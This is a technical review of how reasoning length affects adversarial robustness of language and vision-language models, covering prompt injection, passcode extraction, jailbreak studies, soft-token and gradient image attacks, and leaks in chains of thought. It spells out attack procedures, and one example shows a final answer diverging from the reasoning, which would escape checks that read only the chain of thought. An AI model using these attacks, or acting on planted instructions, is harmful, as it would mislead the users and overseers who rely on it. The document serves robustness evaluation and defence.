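In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used keywords such as "think harder" and, for most models, a maximum number of tokens to request different amounts of reasoning. They then measured how much the models wrote. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest.

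Comparing effort settings can be meaningless if the setting is only loosely linked to how much the model reasons. Suppose a model writes an average of 80 tokens with reasoning off, 2,000 at medium effort and 2,100 at high effort. Output grows 25-fold from off to medium but only 5% from medium to high. If an attack succeeds equally often at medium and high, we learn almost nothing about the effect of extra reasoning, because the model hardly reasoned more at high effort.

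A test of o1-preview by Zaremba and colleagues raises a similar doubt. Forty people tried to make the model break its content rules at five requested levels of reasoning. The levels came in random order and the testers weren't told which was in use, so they couldn't try harder at some than at others. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. Extra reasoning may have made no difference across the three middle levels, or the model may not have reasoned much more. The published results list only the requested levels, so readers can't tell which.

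Sorting responses by the tokens they used instead of the requested level creates a worse problem, because the evaluator chooses the level but length also depends on the model's progress on the question. In their controlled tests, Gema and colleagues avoid this by grouping responses by requested budget and plotting each group's average accuracy against its average length. The groups then differ only in the requested budget, and the horizontal axis still shows how many tokens the model used.

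### Why the longest answers can be the least robust

Zaremba and colleagues found that robustness generally rose with compute, but individual responses that used more compute were not always more robust. At each requested level of compute, they compared the 5% of responses that used the most compute with responses that used a median amount. The attack succeeded more often in the top 5% at every level except the lowest. They call this "nerd sniping" and think the model had become trapped in unproductive loops.

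This is consistent with the overall benefit. A model may write a long chain because the problem is hard or because the attack has already confused it, and either would also make a wrong answer more likely. The following invented figures show how this can happen when 90% of responses are straightforward and 10% are confused.

| Requested effort | Straightforward responses | Confused responses | Attack success overall |
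|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 tokens, attack succeeds in 20% | 1,200 tokens, attack succeeds in 60% | 24% |
| High | 800 tokens, attack succeeds in 5% | 3,000 tokens, attack succeeds in 40% | 8.5% |

Raising the effort level makes the attack succeed less often on both short and long responses, but at either level it succeeds far more often on the long ones. If the evaluator pooled equal numbers of runs at the two levels and sorted them by length, the attack would succeed in 12.5% of responses under 1,000 tokens and 50% of longer ones, which would make reasoning look harmful.

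Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same kind of pattern without an attacker. They resampled answers to competition problems until the reasoning fit under a chosen length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. In one question they inspected, the shorter chain used the right approach immediately, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suggest that short chains tend to be those that started with the right approach.

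Comparing responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, but not for differences between attempts. Gema and colleagues drew five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. The questions were simple counting tasks with irrelevant mathematics inserted. With five such distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when they varied the requested reasoning budget instead, so much of the fall may be a selection effect. Claude Opus 4's accuracy, however, dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both kinds of test, which is much better evidence that asking for more reasoning lowered accuracy.

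Budget forcing can help show whether extra reasoning caused the failures among the longest 5% of reasoning chains in an attack test. The evaluator can force an answer at several earlier points in each chain. If the model already gives the attacker's answer at those points, the later reasoning did not cause the failure. If it gives the right answer early and the attacker's answer late, the extra reasoning may have caused the failure.

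### Logging the reasoning under attack

An attacker can also change how much a model reasons at a given compute setting. Zaremba and colleagues showed that some attacks make a model reason less than usual, which makes it easier to mislead. These attacks worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Attacks can also draw the reasoning towards something irrelevant, so that the model spends many tokens without working on the question. The token count from a clean run therefore cannot replace the count under attack.

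Zaremba and colleagues checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the model's reasoning. In most cases the distribution of compute did not change significantly, and with capped soft tokens it sometimes shifted upwards, so those attacks succeeded for some other reason. A defender can also use reasoning length as a warning sign, since an unusually short chain is easy to detect.

For every response, clean or attacked, the log should include the requested effort level, the number of reasoning tokens, the number of answer tokens and the reason the chain ended. Averages could hide an attack's effect, since it might halve the length of half the chains and lengthen the rest. If an attack cuts the reasoning at high effort to what the model normally does at low effort, those responses still belong in the high-effort group, because they are what a user who selected high effort would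 get. Budget forcing instead tests how well the model resists when the attacker cannot shorten its reasoning.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring responses that run out of tokens. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) calculated leak rates only from replies whose reasoning finished within the limit. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, accuracy dropped sharply because 12 of 30 questions produced responses too long for the model to handle. Leaving such responses out can hide an attack that works by disrupting the reasoning. Suppose 80 of 100 attacked responses finish and the attack succeeds in eight of them. The rate among finished responses is 10%, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on what the other 20 would have answered. The evaluator should report the share of unfinished responses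 beside the main rate.

### Budget forcing on twelve open models

Wu and Xiang used budget forcing to test whether the benefit reported for OpenAI's models also appears in open models. They tested 12 reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: four Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B, three models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, two versions of Phi-4-reasoning, and two STAR-1 models with extra safety training. The budgets ran from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They used three kinds of text attack on each model and measured robustness as the share of cases in which the attack failed. The results in the table are for the final answer only.

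| Attack | Test material | The attack succeeds if | Robustness from 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 500 tasks with an unrelated question planted in the data | The model answers the planted question | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% |
| Prompt extraction | 570 prompts that contain a secret passcode | The reply reveals the exact passcode | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% |
| Harmful requests | 450 requests in 45 categories | GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, finds that the model complied | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout |

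Wu and Xiang added a security specification to the prompt for injection and extraction attacks. They attribute the gains from longer reasoning mainly to this specification, because a longer chain gives the model more opportunity to notice and apply it. They added no specification for harmful requests, and longer reasoning brought little benefit there. Zaremba and colleagues also found little benefit when rules were ambiguous.

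None of these attacks had a norm bound. They came from existing collections and were not optimised against the 12 models, so the results form single rows of the grid. The injection score counts only whether the model ignored the planted question, so a model could score well while doing its real task badly.

The method carries over to bounded attacks more easily than the numbers do. White-box attacks need open weights, and budget forcing sets an open model's compute reproducibly. McDonald and colleagues applied it to InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model. The explanation may carry over to soft tokens, because the prompt can mark the span that the model should ignore. It fits images less well, because an adversarial perturbation is spread over the picture that the model has to read, so no instruction can tell the model which part to ignore.

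### When the chain of thought counts as output

All of these gains depend on judging only the final answer. Wu and Xiang rescored the same three attacks by checking the chain of thought for the malicious content, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, robustness fell as reasoning grew longer, which they call an inverse scaling law. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

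How much the content of the reasoning chain matters depends on what the attacker wants. A passcode in a visible chain is a leak even if the final answer omits it. In the injection test, a model may write down the answer to the planted question and then decide to leave it out of the final answer. An attacker who wanted to change the final answer has then gained nothing. Wu and Xiang also make this distinction. Likewise, in the arithmetic tasks, a chain that considers 42 and rejects it is a successful defence. The evaluator should decide before the test whether content that appears only in the chain counts as a successful attack.

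Hiding the reasoning chain isn't enough to prevent harm when a model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and Xiang simulated this by telling open models they could write calls to outside programs in their reasoning, then planting instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack at 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% at 8,000. The calls were simulated and the model had no built-in tools, so the size of the effect on real agents is uncertain.

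Privacy studies have found the same split between answers and reasoning. In Green and colleagues' tests, the increase from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers more private but raised the share of chains containing private data by 12.35 points. Otroshi Shahreza put other people's records in the prompt with an instruction to keep them confidential. Switching reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked records from 55% to 42%, but counting leaks in the reasoning as well brought the total to 65%. For Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, even the leaks in answers increased, from 69% to 79%. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that leaks in the final response fell from 89.4% to 81.4% when reasoning was switched on for four models, though some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning. Reasoning thus often reduces leaks in final answers, but not always,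 and exposing the chain can more than cancel the reduction.

### Why a longer chain has more chances to leak

Suppose each token has the same chance p of being bad, meaning that it reveals something it should not, and that the tokens are independent. One token is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all L tokens of a chain are harmless with probability (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>. The chance of at least one bad token is therefore

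$$P(\text{at least one bad token in } L) = 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

If p is one in a thousand, a chain of 100 tokens has a 9.5% chance of leaking. At 16,000 tokens, only about one chain in nine million doesn't leak. The final answer is different because the attacker sees only what the model settles on at the end. More reasoning can make that answer safer while giving the chain more places to leak.

The chance of a leak can't fall as a model extends the same chain, because anything leaked in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000. This holds without assuming independence. Budget forcing extends the same chain, but a higher effort setting may not, because the model may write differently from the first token. The formula for how quickly the chance rises does depend on p being constant.

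The figures for R1-Qwen-14B allow a rough test of the formula. Robustness of 90% at 100 tokens implies a p of about 0.001, which predicts almost no clean chains at 16,000 tokens. Wu and Xiang report only that robustness at that length was "below 20%". If it was close to 20%, p would be about 0.0001, which predicts 99% robustness at 100 tokens instead of 90%. A single p fits both figures only if nearly every long chain leaked. The tool-call results fit the formula with a p of about 0.000017, which gives 87% robustness at 8,000 tokens and 99.8% at 100, but two points are too few to confirm the formula.

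The risk p is probably not constant. Some prompts are far more likely than others to cause a leak, so the vulnerable chains leak early and those that remain are mostly safe. Within a chain, the risk may be high while the model reads through the prompt and low once it has moved on to the task. Green and colleagues found that models mostly leak private data by recalling it when asked for it, for example by writing down the user's age. Inserting "Wait" could raise the risk again by making the model return to the prompt.

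A better test records where the first bad token appears in each chain and plots the share of chains with no bad token up to each length. A constant p gives a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. If the curve flattens, either the prompts differ in risk or the risk falls as a chain goes on. Sampling many chains from each prompt and plotting each prompt separately helps distinguish these two explanations.

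## Optimising soft tokens against a reasoning model

Soft-token attacks use the target model's own gradients to optimise the attacker's input, unlike the ready-made text attacks that Wu and Xiang used. Zaremba and colleagues ran soft-token attacks on OpenAI's o1 models. The norm-capped versions are the only bounded attacks in their study for which they varied both budgets.

### From prompt tuning to an attack

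Engineers first optimised soft tokens for prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a few input vectors and leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found that the trained vectors lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warned that attackers might exploit vectors that nobody can interpret.

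In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) turned the method into an attack on Llama2-7b-chat, an open chat model. They put no limit on the vectors and optimised them until the model began its reply to a harmful request by agreeing, since a model that has started to agree tends to continue. The attack worked on every request they tested and took 8.8 gradient computations on average, orders of magnitude fewer than attacks on text needed at the time.

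In the follow-up *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised a single set of vectors over many requests and tested it on unseen ones. When they trained on half the requests, the attack worked on nearly all the others at least once during the optimisation, but the vectors from the last step always did worse than vectors from earlier steps.

Chat models start answering immediately, so these attackers only had to control the first few words of the answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and the attacker needs a training target for those tokens too.

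### The procedure

Zaremba and colleagues used arithmetic and MATH problems with the attacker's span between the ignore tags. Their test has four steps:

1. Split the problems into a training set and a test set.
2. Sample the model's responses to the training problems at several levels of compute, and keep the chains of thought.
3. Follow each chain with the attacker's answer. Adjust the soft tokens by gradient descent so that the model assigns a higher probability to this combined text.
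4. Put the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let the model reason and answer freely at several levels of compute, and count how often it gives the attacker's answer.

Let V be the soft tokens, x<sub>i</sub> a training problem with its prompt, c<sub>i</sub> the sampled chain and a<sub>i</sub> the attacker's answer. Step 3 then amounts to

$$\max_{V} \; \sum_i \Big[ \log P(c_i \mid x_i, V) + \log P(a_i \mid x_i, V, c_i) \Big]$$

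The first term is high when the model would still write the sampled chain with the soft tokens in its prompt. The second is high when the model would give the attacker's answer after writing that chain.

### What a fixed chain implies

The chain has to stay fixed because gradients can't pass through sampling. When a model writes freely, it picks one token after another, and a tiny change to a soft token either leaves a pick unchanged or switches it to a different token. If the text is already given, a program can compute the probability of every token in one pass and work out how each number in V affects those probabilities.

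Under this choice, the soft tokens have to make the model reason correctly and then contradict itself in the last line, because the sampled chains mostly reach the right answer, at least on easy problems. The optimisation never searches for soft tokens that cause a mistake partway through the reasoning, though these may exist and might work better.

The objective is also only a stand-in for the success rate. The probability that the model gives the attacker's answer is a sum over every chain c it might write, and the objective looks at one of them:

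$$P(a_i \mid x_i, V) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x_i, V)\, P(a_i \mid x_i, V, c) \;\ge\; P(c_i \mid x_i, V)\, P(a_i \mid x_i, V, c_i)$$

Raising the objective therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, but that bound is extremely low. A chain of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 10<sup>−46</sup>. The attack works in practice only if vectors fitted to the sampled chains also work on the similar chains that the model writes in the test. If the soft tokens disturb the reasoning, the model writes text unlike anything in the training set, and the switch at the end may fail.

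Longer reasoning could make this attack harder because the soft tokens have more text to leave undisturbed, which has little to do with the model checking its work. A chain of 5,000 tokens is ten times as long as a chain of 500, while the answer is still only a token or two. Zaremba and colleagues sampled training chains at several levels of compute and seem to have fitted each set of soft tokens to all of them together. An evaluator with an open model could instead optimise a separate set for each level. If the benefit of reasoning then shrank, part of the original benefit came from the soft tokens' poor fit to long chains.

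### Vectors a thousand times too long

Without the norm cap, the soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the ordinary length. A plausible reason this helps the attacker is that language models usually add each layer's result to a running vector for each token. If that vector starts out 1,000 times too long, the additions barely change it, and the attacker's signal reaches the later layers almost intact. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published o1's design.

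Every few steps, a projection enforces the norm cap r. It shortens any vector v that is longer than r and keeps its direction:

$$v \leftarrow r \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

PGD on images usually projects the perturbation back into the permitted region after every step. Projecting less often lets the vectors leave that region between projections, so an evaluator has to apply the cap once more before the final test. This can undo part of what the last few steps achieved, because a vector that worked at three times the permitted length may not work at the permitted length.

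Zaremba and colleagues warn that the cap makes optimisation harder, so they are less confident that the capped attack is as strong as it could be. When capped tokens fail, the optimiser may have missed a vector that works.

### Results by tokens, steps and compute

| Soft tokens | What the attacker varied | Task and goal | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, apparently uncapped | Optimisation steps | The mathematical tasks | More reasoning helps the defender in nearly all of them |
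| Uncapped | Number of tokens | One of the nine combinations of task and goal | Success soon approaches one |
| Capped | Number of tokens | Multiplication, right answer plus one | More reasoning helps, but enough tokens remain quite effective at all levels of compute tested |
| Two, capped | Optimisation steps | Multiplication, right answer plus one | More reasoning helps, though training is somewhat unstable |

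Zaremba and colleagues plot these results without giving percentages in the text, so the table shows only directions. They also don't fit a slope to the lines of equal success. The results support the claim that reasoning helps against a soft-token attacker of fixed strength, but they don't show whether the attacker or the defender gains when both double their effort. The third row shows that an attacker who can add tokens could still succeed against the longest reasoning tested.

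The number of steps is an awkward measure of attacker effort. Schwinn and colleagues found that their last vectors were worse than earlier ones, so a run of 1,000 steps can end with a weaker attack than it had after 300. For the third row of the table, Zaremba and colleagues avoided this problem by using a small validation set, separate from the test problems, to choose the best step. Evaluators who plot results against steps could likewise show the best vectors found within each number of steps. A longer run would then appear weaker only if its chosen vectors did better on the validation set but worse on the test problems.

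The defender did worst when the problem was relatively hard and the attacker's goal relatively easy. Making the model answer 42 to every problem may be easier because the soft tokens only need to raise the probability of one number at the end of the chain. If the goal is the right answer plus one, the number changes with each problem, so the soft tokens have to make the model do an extra calculation. The model is probably also less certain of its answer to a hard problem, which may make that answer easier to change.

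This matters for the capped results, which cover only multiplication with the goal of the right answer plus one. That combines a fairly easy problem with one of the harder goals, so it is probably not where the defender is weakest. Capped tokens might do considerably better on MATH problems with the goal of 42. (The confusion between two-digit and four-digit problems doesn't affect these results. The published soft-token example multiplies two-digit numbers, and the captions that mention four digits belong to other attacks.)

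### Two chains of thought under attack

Zaremba and colleagues published one chain of thought for each kind of soft token. In the first, the attacker used a single uncapped token to try to make the model answer 42. The problem asked for the smallest positive whole number b for which x² + bx + 2008 factors into (x + m)(x + n), where m and n are whole numbers. This requires m and n to multiply to 2008 and add up to b. The model listed the possible pairs and their sums and correctly chose 8 and 251, which add up to 259.

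The model then restated the prompt, writing "42" where the soft token stood. It quoted the instruction to ignore the text between the tags, decided to follow it, and repeated that the answer was 259, but its final line gave the answer as 42.

The model solved the problem, identified the suspicious span and applied the security specification correctly, but the attack still succeeded because the final answer did not follow from this reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues point out that they had trained the soft token to produce this behaviour. A longer chain of the same kind would not obviously have helped, because the model's check was already correct. Anyone judging the model's safety from its chain of thought alone would have missed the failure, which a separate program would have detected by comparing the chain's conclusion with the final answer.

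The second example used capped soft tokens with the problem 86 × 72. The model restated the prompt several times and wrote something different between the tags each time, including "ournemouth", "arrollo" and a string of character codes. It wrote that the string seemed obfuscated, quoted the instruction to ignore it, and correctly answered 6192. Zaremba and colleagues describe the model as seeming to "rub its eyes", and suggest that capped tokens cannot preserve the full chain of thought.

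Reasoning may have rescued the answer by giving the model room to reread the prompt and work out which part was the question. With a very short chain, it might have had to answer while still confused. The soft tokens may also have undermined the attack by leading the model to fill its chain with remarks about garbled strings. The optimisation had fitted the tokens to ordinary chains, so they may no longer have been able to switch the answer to a wrong one.

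The two examples differ in the problem as well as the cap, and each is a single response, so they can't show that capping caused the difference. They suggest that reasoning helps when the attack has to work through the chain of thought and does little when the attack acts on the answer directly.

An evaluator could check this on an open model by using budget forcing to get an answer at several points in each chain and seeing whether the attacker's answer becomes rarer later in the chain.

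### Tests on open reasoning models

Such a test needs open weights, and two studies have run related attacks on open reasoning models. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised one vector to keep a model reasoning forever. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20 hard problems, held the answers fixed, and adjusted the vector to raise the probability of words such as "Wait" and "But" after each punctuation mark that could end a step. The sampled answers all came from one model, and the vectors optimised on them also worked on three others.

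The first test placed the vector in front of 50 school-level word problems given to R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. The model reached the 4,000-token limit on every problem, compared with 2% of problems without the vector. The attack also made all four models reach the limit every time on three sets of mathematics problems. Prompts that asked for concise reasoning did not stop the attack, and neither did a method that skips the reasoning stage.

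A vector optimised on one problem reached a low loss but worked poorly on new problems, whereas optimising on 20 problems was enough for it to generalise. Twenty problems is a useful starting point for anyone repeating the o1 test, although training a vector to cause a wrong answer that changes with each problem may take more data than training one to cause an endless loop.

The attack also shows that an attacker can use test-time compute against the defender. A higher token limit lets the model generate for longer, and Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same success at 20,000 tokens. Because they aimed to exhaust the budget, we can't tell from their study how accurate the model would have been if the evaluator had cut its reasoning short and forced an answer.

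Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, made small changes to the question's embeddings, within an ℓ∞ limit. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. Each model had to give its answer before explaining it, so extra reasoning could not improve the answer. The attack aimed to make the explanation wrong while keeping the answer right.

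Neither study varies the length of reasoning while an attacker optimises towards a wrong answer, so neither repeats the grid from the o1 test. Most of the soft-token evidence on how reasoning length affects such attacks therefore still comes from two closed models from 2024, whose weights outside researchers cannot use.

### Does a soft-token result limit what text can do?

Zaremba and colleagues call soft tokens an unrealistic attack, since ordinary users cannot enter vectors, but suggest that the attack may give an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success. Every real token has an embedding, so any text of k tokens can also be entered as k uncapped soft tokens. The best uncapped soft tokens must therefore do at least as well as the best text of the same length.

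The bound applies to the best possible soft tokens, and an evaluator only has the ones the optimiser found. Write R<sub>text</sub> for the success rate of the best text of k tokens, R<sub>soft</sub> for that of the best k soft tokens, and R<sub>found</sub> for the rate that the evaluator measured. Then

$$R_{\text{text}} \le R_{\text{soft}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{found}} \le R_{\text{soft}}$$

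These do not determine whether R<sub>text</sub> or R<sub>found</sub> is larger. A measured success rate of 5% with soft tokens does not prove that text attacks succeed at most 5% of the time, unless there is good reason to think the optimiser came close to the best vectors.

The argument also doesn't extend from a test with one or two soft tokens to an attacker who fills the span with thousands of words. The cap weakens the bound further because r is the average length of a real embedding. Any token with a longer embedding falls outside the limit, and so does any text that contains it. An evaluator can include all text of k tokens in the capped set by setting r to the length of the longest real embedding.

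Jiang and colleagues show how much the size limit matters by comparing their embedding attack with one that inserted extra tokens into the question, adding up to a fifth to its length. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the table shows the share of problems on which both the answer and the explanation remained correct, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Problems | Limit on the embedding change | After inserted tokens | After the embedding change |
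|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic (SingleEq) | 0.02 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.005 | 28.3% | 59.3% |
| Common-sense questions (StrategyQA) | 0.03 | 43.4% | 10.0% |

The embedding attack did more damage than inserted tokens on two sets. On the set with the tightest limit, inserted tokens did more damage to all five models, and on Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B they did more damage on every set. The two attacks permit different changes, and the results show that a model that resists small changes to its embeddings may not resist inserted text. Some of the damage from inserted tokens may have occurred because they made the questions harder to understand, although Jiang and colleagues used a language model to reject insertions that changed the meaning.

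A high success rate with soft tokens is even weaker evidence about text attacks, because the vectors that succeed usually match no words. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their vector with the nearest real token, the loss returned to about its level before training. They then tried to find a vector that would still work after the replacement. Adding random noise during training, up to ten times the typical spread of values in real embeddings, produced a vector that withstood large disturbances but still failed when they swapped in a real token. They also tried replacing the vector with real tokens every 300 steps and continuing from there, but the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not shrink. In the end they wrote the vector into the model's embedding table, which only someone who distributes the model can do.

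Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 gives an attacker about 17 bits of freedom, while setting a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each gives 65,536. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found in small-scale prompt-tuning experiments that vectors matching no token also do well at harmless tasks. Attacks using uncapped soft tokens can therefore succeed nearly every time even when text attacks almost never do.

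Robustness to vectors and robustness to text are still related in practice. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) trained five models to resist attacks on their embeddings, which also made them substantially more robust to three kinds of text attack. The relation has limits, since *MixAT* (2025) reports better protection when training applies the embedding changes on top of adversarial text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model's weights, another attack ordinary users can't carry out, tended to give conservative estimates of the worst an attacker could do through the input. This supports using powerful attacks as a cautious guide to weaker ones, but the finding is a tendency across models and attacks and may not hold for a particular model.

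The soft-token results may apply more to images than to text, because an image encoder's vectors, like soft tokens, don't have to match any word. Zaremba and colleagues suggest gradient attacks on image inputs as a more realistic subject for future work. An image attacker still has less freedom than a soft-token attacker, because the encoder can produce only some vectors and ε limits how much each pixel can change.

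## Optimising an image when the model's weights are known

An attacker who has downloaded an open VLM can compute gradients with respect to an image's pixels, use them to optimise the image, and then upload it like any other. This works almost every time against undefended models, with perturbations too small for a person to notice. It is less clear whether extra test-time compute makes the attack harder. The main white-box experiments on this, by McDonald and colleagues, add compute by lengthening the prompt, which is quite different from letting a model reason.

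### PGD on a vision-language model

The attacker's loss L(x, p, y) is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes a chosen text y, here in reply to the image x and the prompt p. In a targeted attack, y is the answer the attacker wants, and each step lowers L:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big( x^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, p, y)\big) \Big)$$

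Here α is the step size, and Π<sub>ε</sub> moves every colour value back to within ε of the original and within the range that an image can store. In an untargeted attack, y is the correct answer and the minus sign becomes a plus. In practice, each step goes as follows:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projection layer converts these to the format of word embeddings, and the language model receives them together with the prompt.
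2. The program appends y and reads off the probability of each of its tokens, which gives L.
3. It computes the gradient of L backwards through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to every colour value. The weights stay fixed.
4. It moves every colour value by α in the helpful direction and applies Π<sub>ε</sub>.
5. It lets the model answer freely and checks whether the attack has succeeded.

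If a colour value starts at 120, with ε at 16/255 and α at 6/255, it must stay between 104 and 136. While the gradient is positive, raising the value would raise L, so the attacker lowers it to 114 and then to 108. A third step would take it to 102, so the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient then becomes negative, the next step raises the value to 110. Each step depends only on the gradient's sign, not its size. A value that started at 5 could go down only to 0, because colour values can't be negative.

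Attacks that take many gradient steps do much more damage than attacks that take one. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model as it captioned photographs from the standard COCO collection. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares each caption with several written by people and can exceed 100. The score was 119.0 on clean photographs. At an ε of 8/255, it fell to 95.6 after a single gradient step, 22.8 after 100 steps of PGD, and 12.5 after 100 steps of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version that adjusts its own step size.

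As with soft tokens, if the model reasons before it answers, y has to include a fixed chain of thought, and the attack may fail if the model writes a different one. One way to avoid this is to optimise the image without using the language model.

### Attacking only the encoder

In a typical VLM, the picture affects the output only through the vectors z that leave the encoder and the projection layer. For a chain of thought c and an answer a,

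$$P(c, a \mid x, p) = P(c \mid z, p) \, P(a \mid z, p, c)$$

Both terms depend on the pixels only through z. If an attacker could make a photograph of a dog produce exactly the same z as a photograph of a boat, the model could not tell the two apart however long it reasoned, unless it could crop the picture and encode it again while reasoning. Real attacks don't match z exactly, so z may still hold traces of the dog that longer reasoning could in principle use, though how much remains has to be measured.

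Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, tested how much damage an attacker can do with the encoder alone. CLIP cuts a picture into squares and produces one vector for each, as well as a summary vector for the whole picture. LLaVA uses the vectors for the squares. The attack maximises the difference in direction between these vectors before and after the perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\cos\big(f(x+\delta), \, f(x)\big)$$

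The attacker doesn't need a question, a correct answer or a language model. The optimisation should start from a slightly perturbed image, because the gradient of the cosine similarity is zero when the two images are identical.

Mei and colleagues also prove that if the projection layer is linear, with a weight matrix W, the size of the change in its output is at least the size of the change in its input times the smallest singular value of W, which is the least that W can stretch any vector. So if that value is above zero, some of the damage always gets through. This guarantees that the language model receives different vectors, but not that it gives a different answer. The proof also does not strictly cover LLaVA-1.5, which they attacked, because its projection is a small network with more than one layer.

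Their measurements are better evidence. The table compares their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with two attacks that use the whole model. TextVQA is a set of questions about text in photographs. The time listed is for the whole COCO set, and the figures for the two full-model attacks are estimates from a smaller sample.

| Attack at 4/255 | COCO caption score | TextVQA accuracy | Time for COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
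| None | 115.5 | 37.1% | – |
| APGD through the whole model | 13.1 | 8.1% | 25.5 hours |
| Ensemble of attacks through the whole model | 3.1 | 0.0% | 41.9 hours |
| Encoder only | 7.1 | 10.1% | 8.5 hours |

The encoder-only attack used no knowledge of the task, yet it beat a single APGD run on captions. It was less effective than the ensemble, particularly on questions, where an attacker who knows the right answer can tell which details to destroy. Its effectiveness also depended on which vectors it targeted, and targeting CLIP's summary vector instead left a caption score of 25.5.

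On VQAv2, a broader set of questions about pictures, accuracy fell only from 74.5% to 38.4%. This may be partly because a model can guess many answers from the question alone. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA gave more attention to the prompt and less to the image when it answered questions than when it wrote captions. Evaluators who test reasoning on such questions should therefore also run them with a blank image. Otherwise, an improvement under attack might mean that the model has become better at guessing without using the image.

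An encoder-only attack also lets the evaluator use the same image at every level of test-time compute, because the image is not fitted to any prompt or chain of thought. If reasoning helps against an attack on the whole model but not against an encoder-only attack, the benefit may come from the whole-model attack being poorly fitted to long chains of thought.

### The same ε with a stronger attack

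Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around different image encoders and attacked each on 500 pictures per data set. For three of the encoders, the table gives averages over two captioning sets (CIDEr) and four question-answering sets (accuracy in per cent). CLIP has no defence. FARE is CLIP after brief adversarial training, and AdvXLCLIP-L had adversarial training on a very large set of captioned web pictures.

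| Task and encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Captions, FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Captions, AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Questions, CLIP | 54.6 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Questions, FARE | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Questions, AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

The starred column uses the same ε as the column before it but a different attack. The ordinary attack runs APGD once against one correct caption or answer, at half precision to save time. For the starred column, Malik and colleagues attacked several correct captions or answers, set aside the pictures whose scores had fallen far enough, and attacked the rest again at higher precision. This lowered FARE's caption score from 39.0 to 13.0, a bigger drop than doubling ε caused. A claim that a model "resists attacks at 8/255" therefore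 needs a description of the attack as well as the bound.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the attacks do their damage mainly by changing the encoder's output. They compared the vectors that the language model receives for clean and attacked versions of each picture. The cosine similarity was 0.53 for CLIP and about 0.95 for their best-defended model. Adding random noise to the attacked pictures raised CLIP's similarity to 0.71, and its captions and answers recovered to levels comparable with the robust models'. The language model had not changed, so the recovery must have come from the better vectors. The noise also worked against an attacker who expected it and averaged over many noisy copies, though Malik and colleagues do not claim it would work against a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

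Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a larger language model did not help either. At 8/255, APGD brought LLaVA's caption score down to 12.5 with 7 billion parameters and 7.0 with 13 billion. On three of the four question sets the larger model did somewhat better, but both models lost more than half their accuracy on all four. (Only the results at 8/255 are usable for this comparison, because many of the published figures for the larger model at 4/255 and 16/255 repeat the smaller model's.)

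### Changing the prompt after the attack

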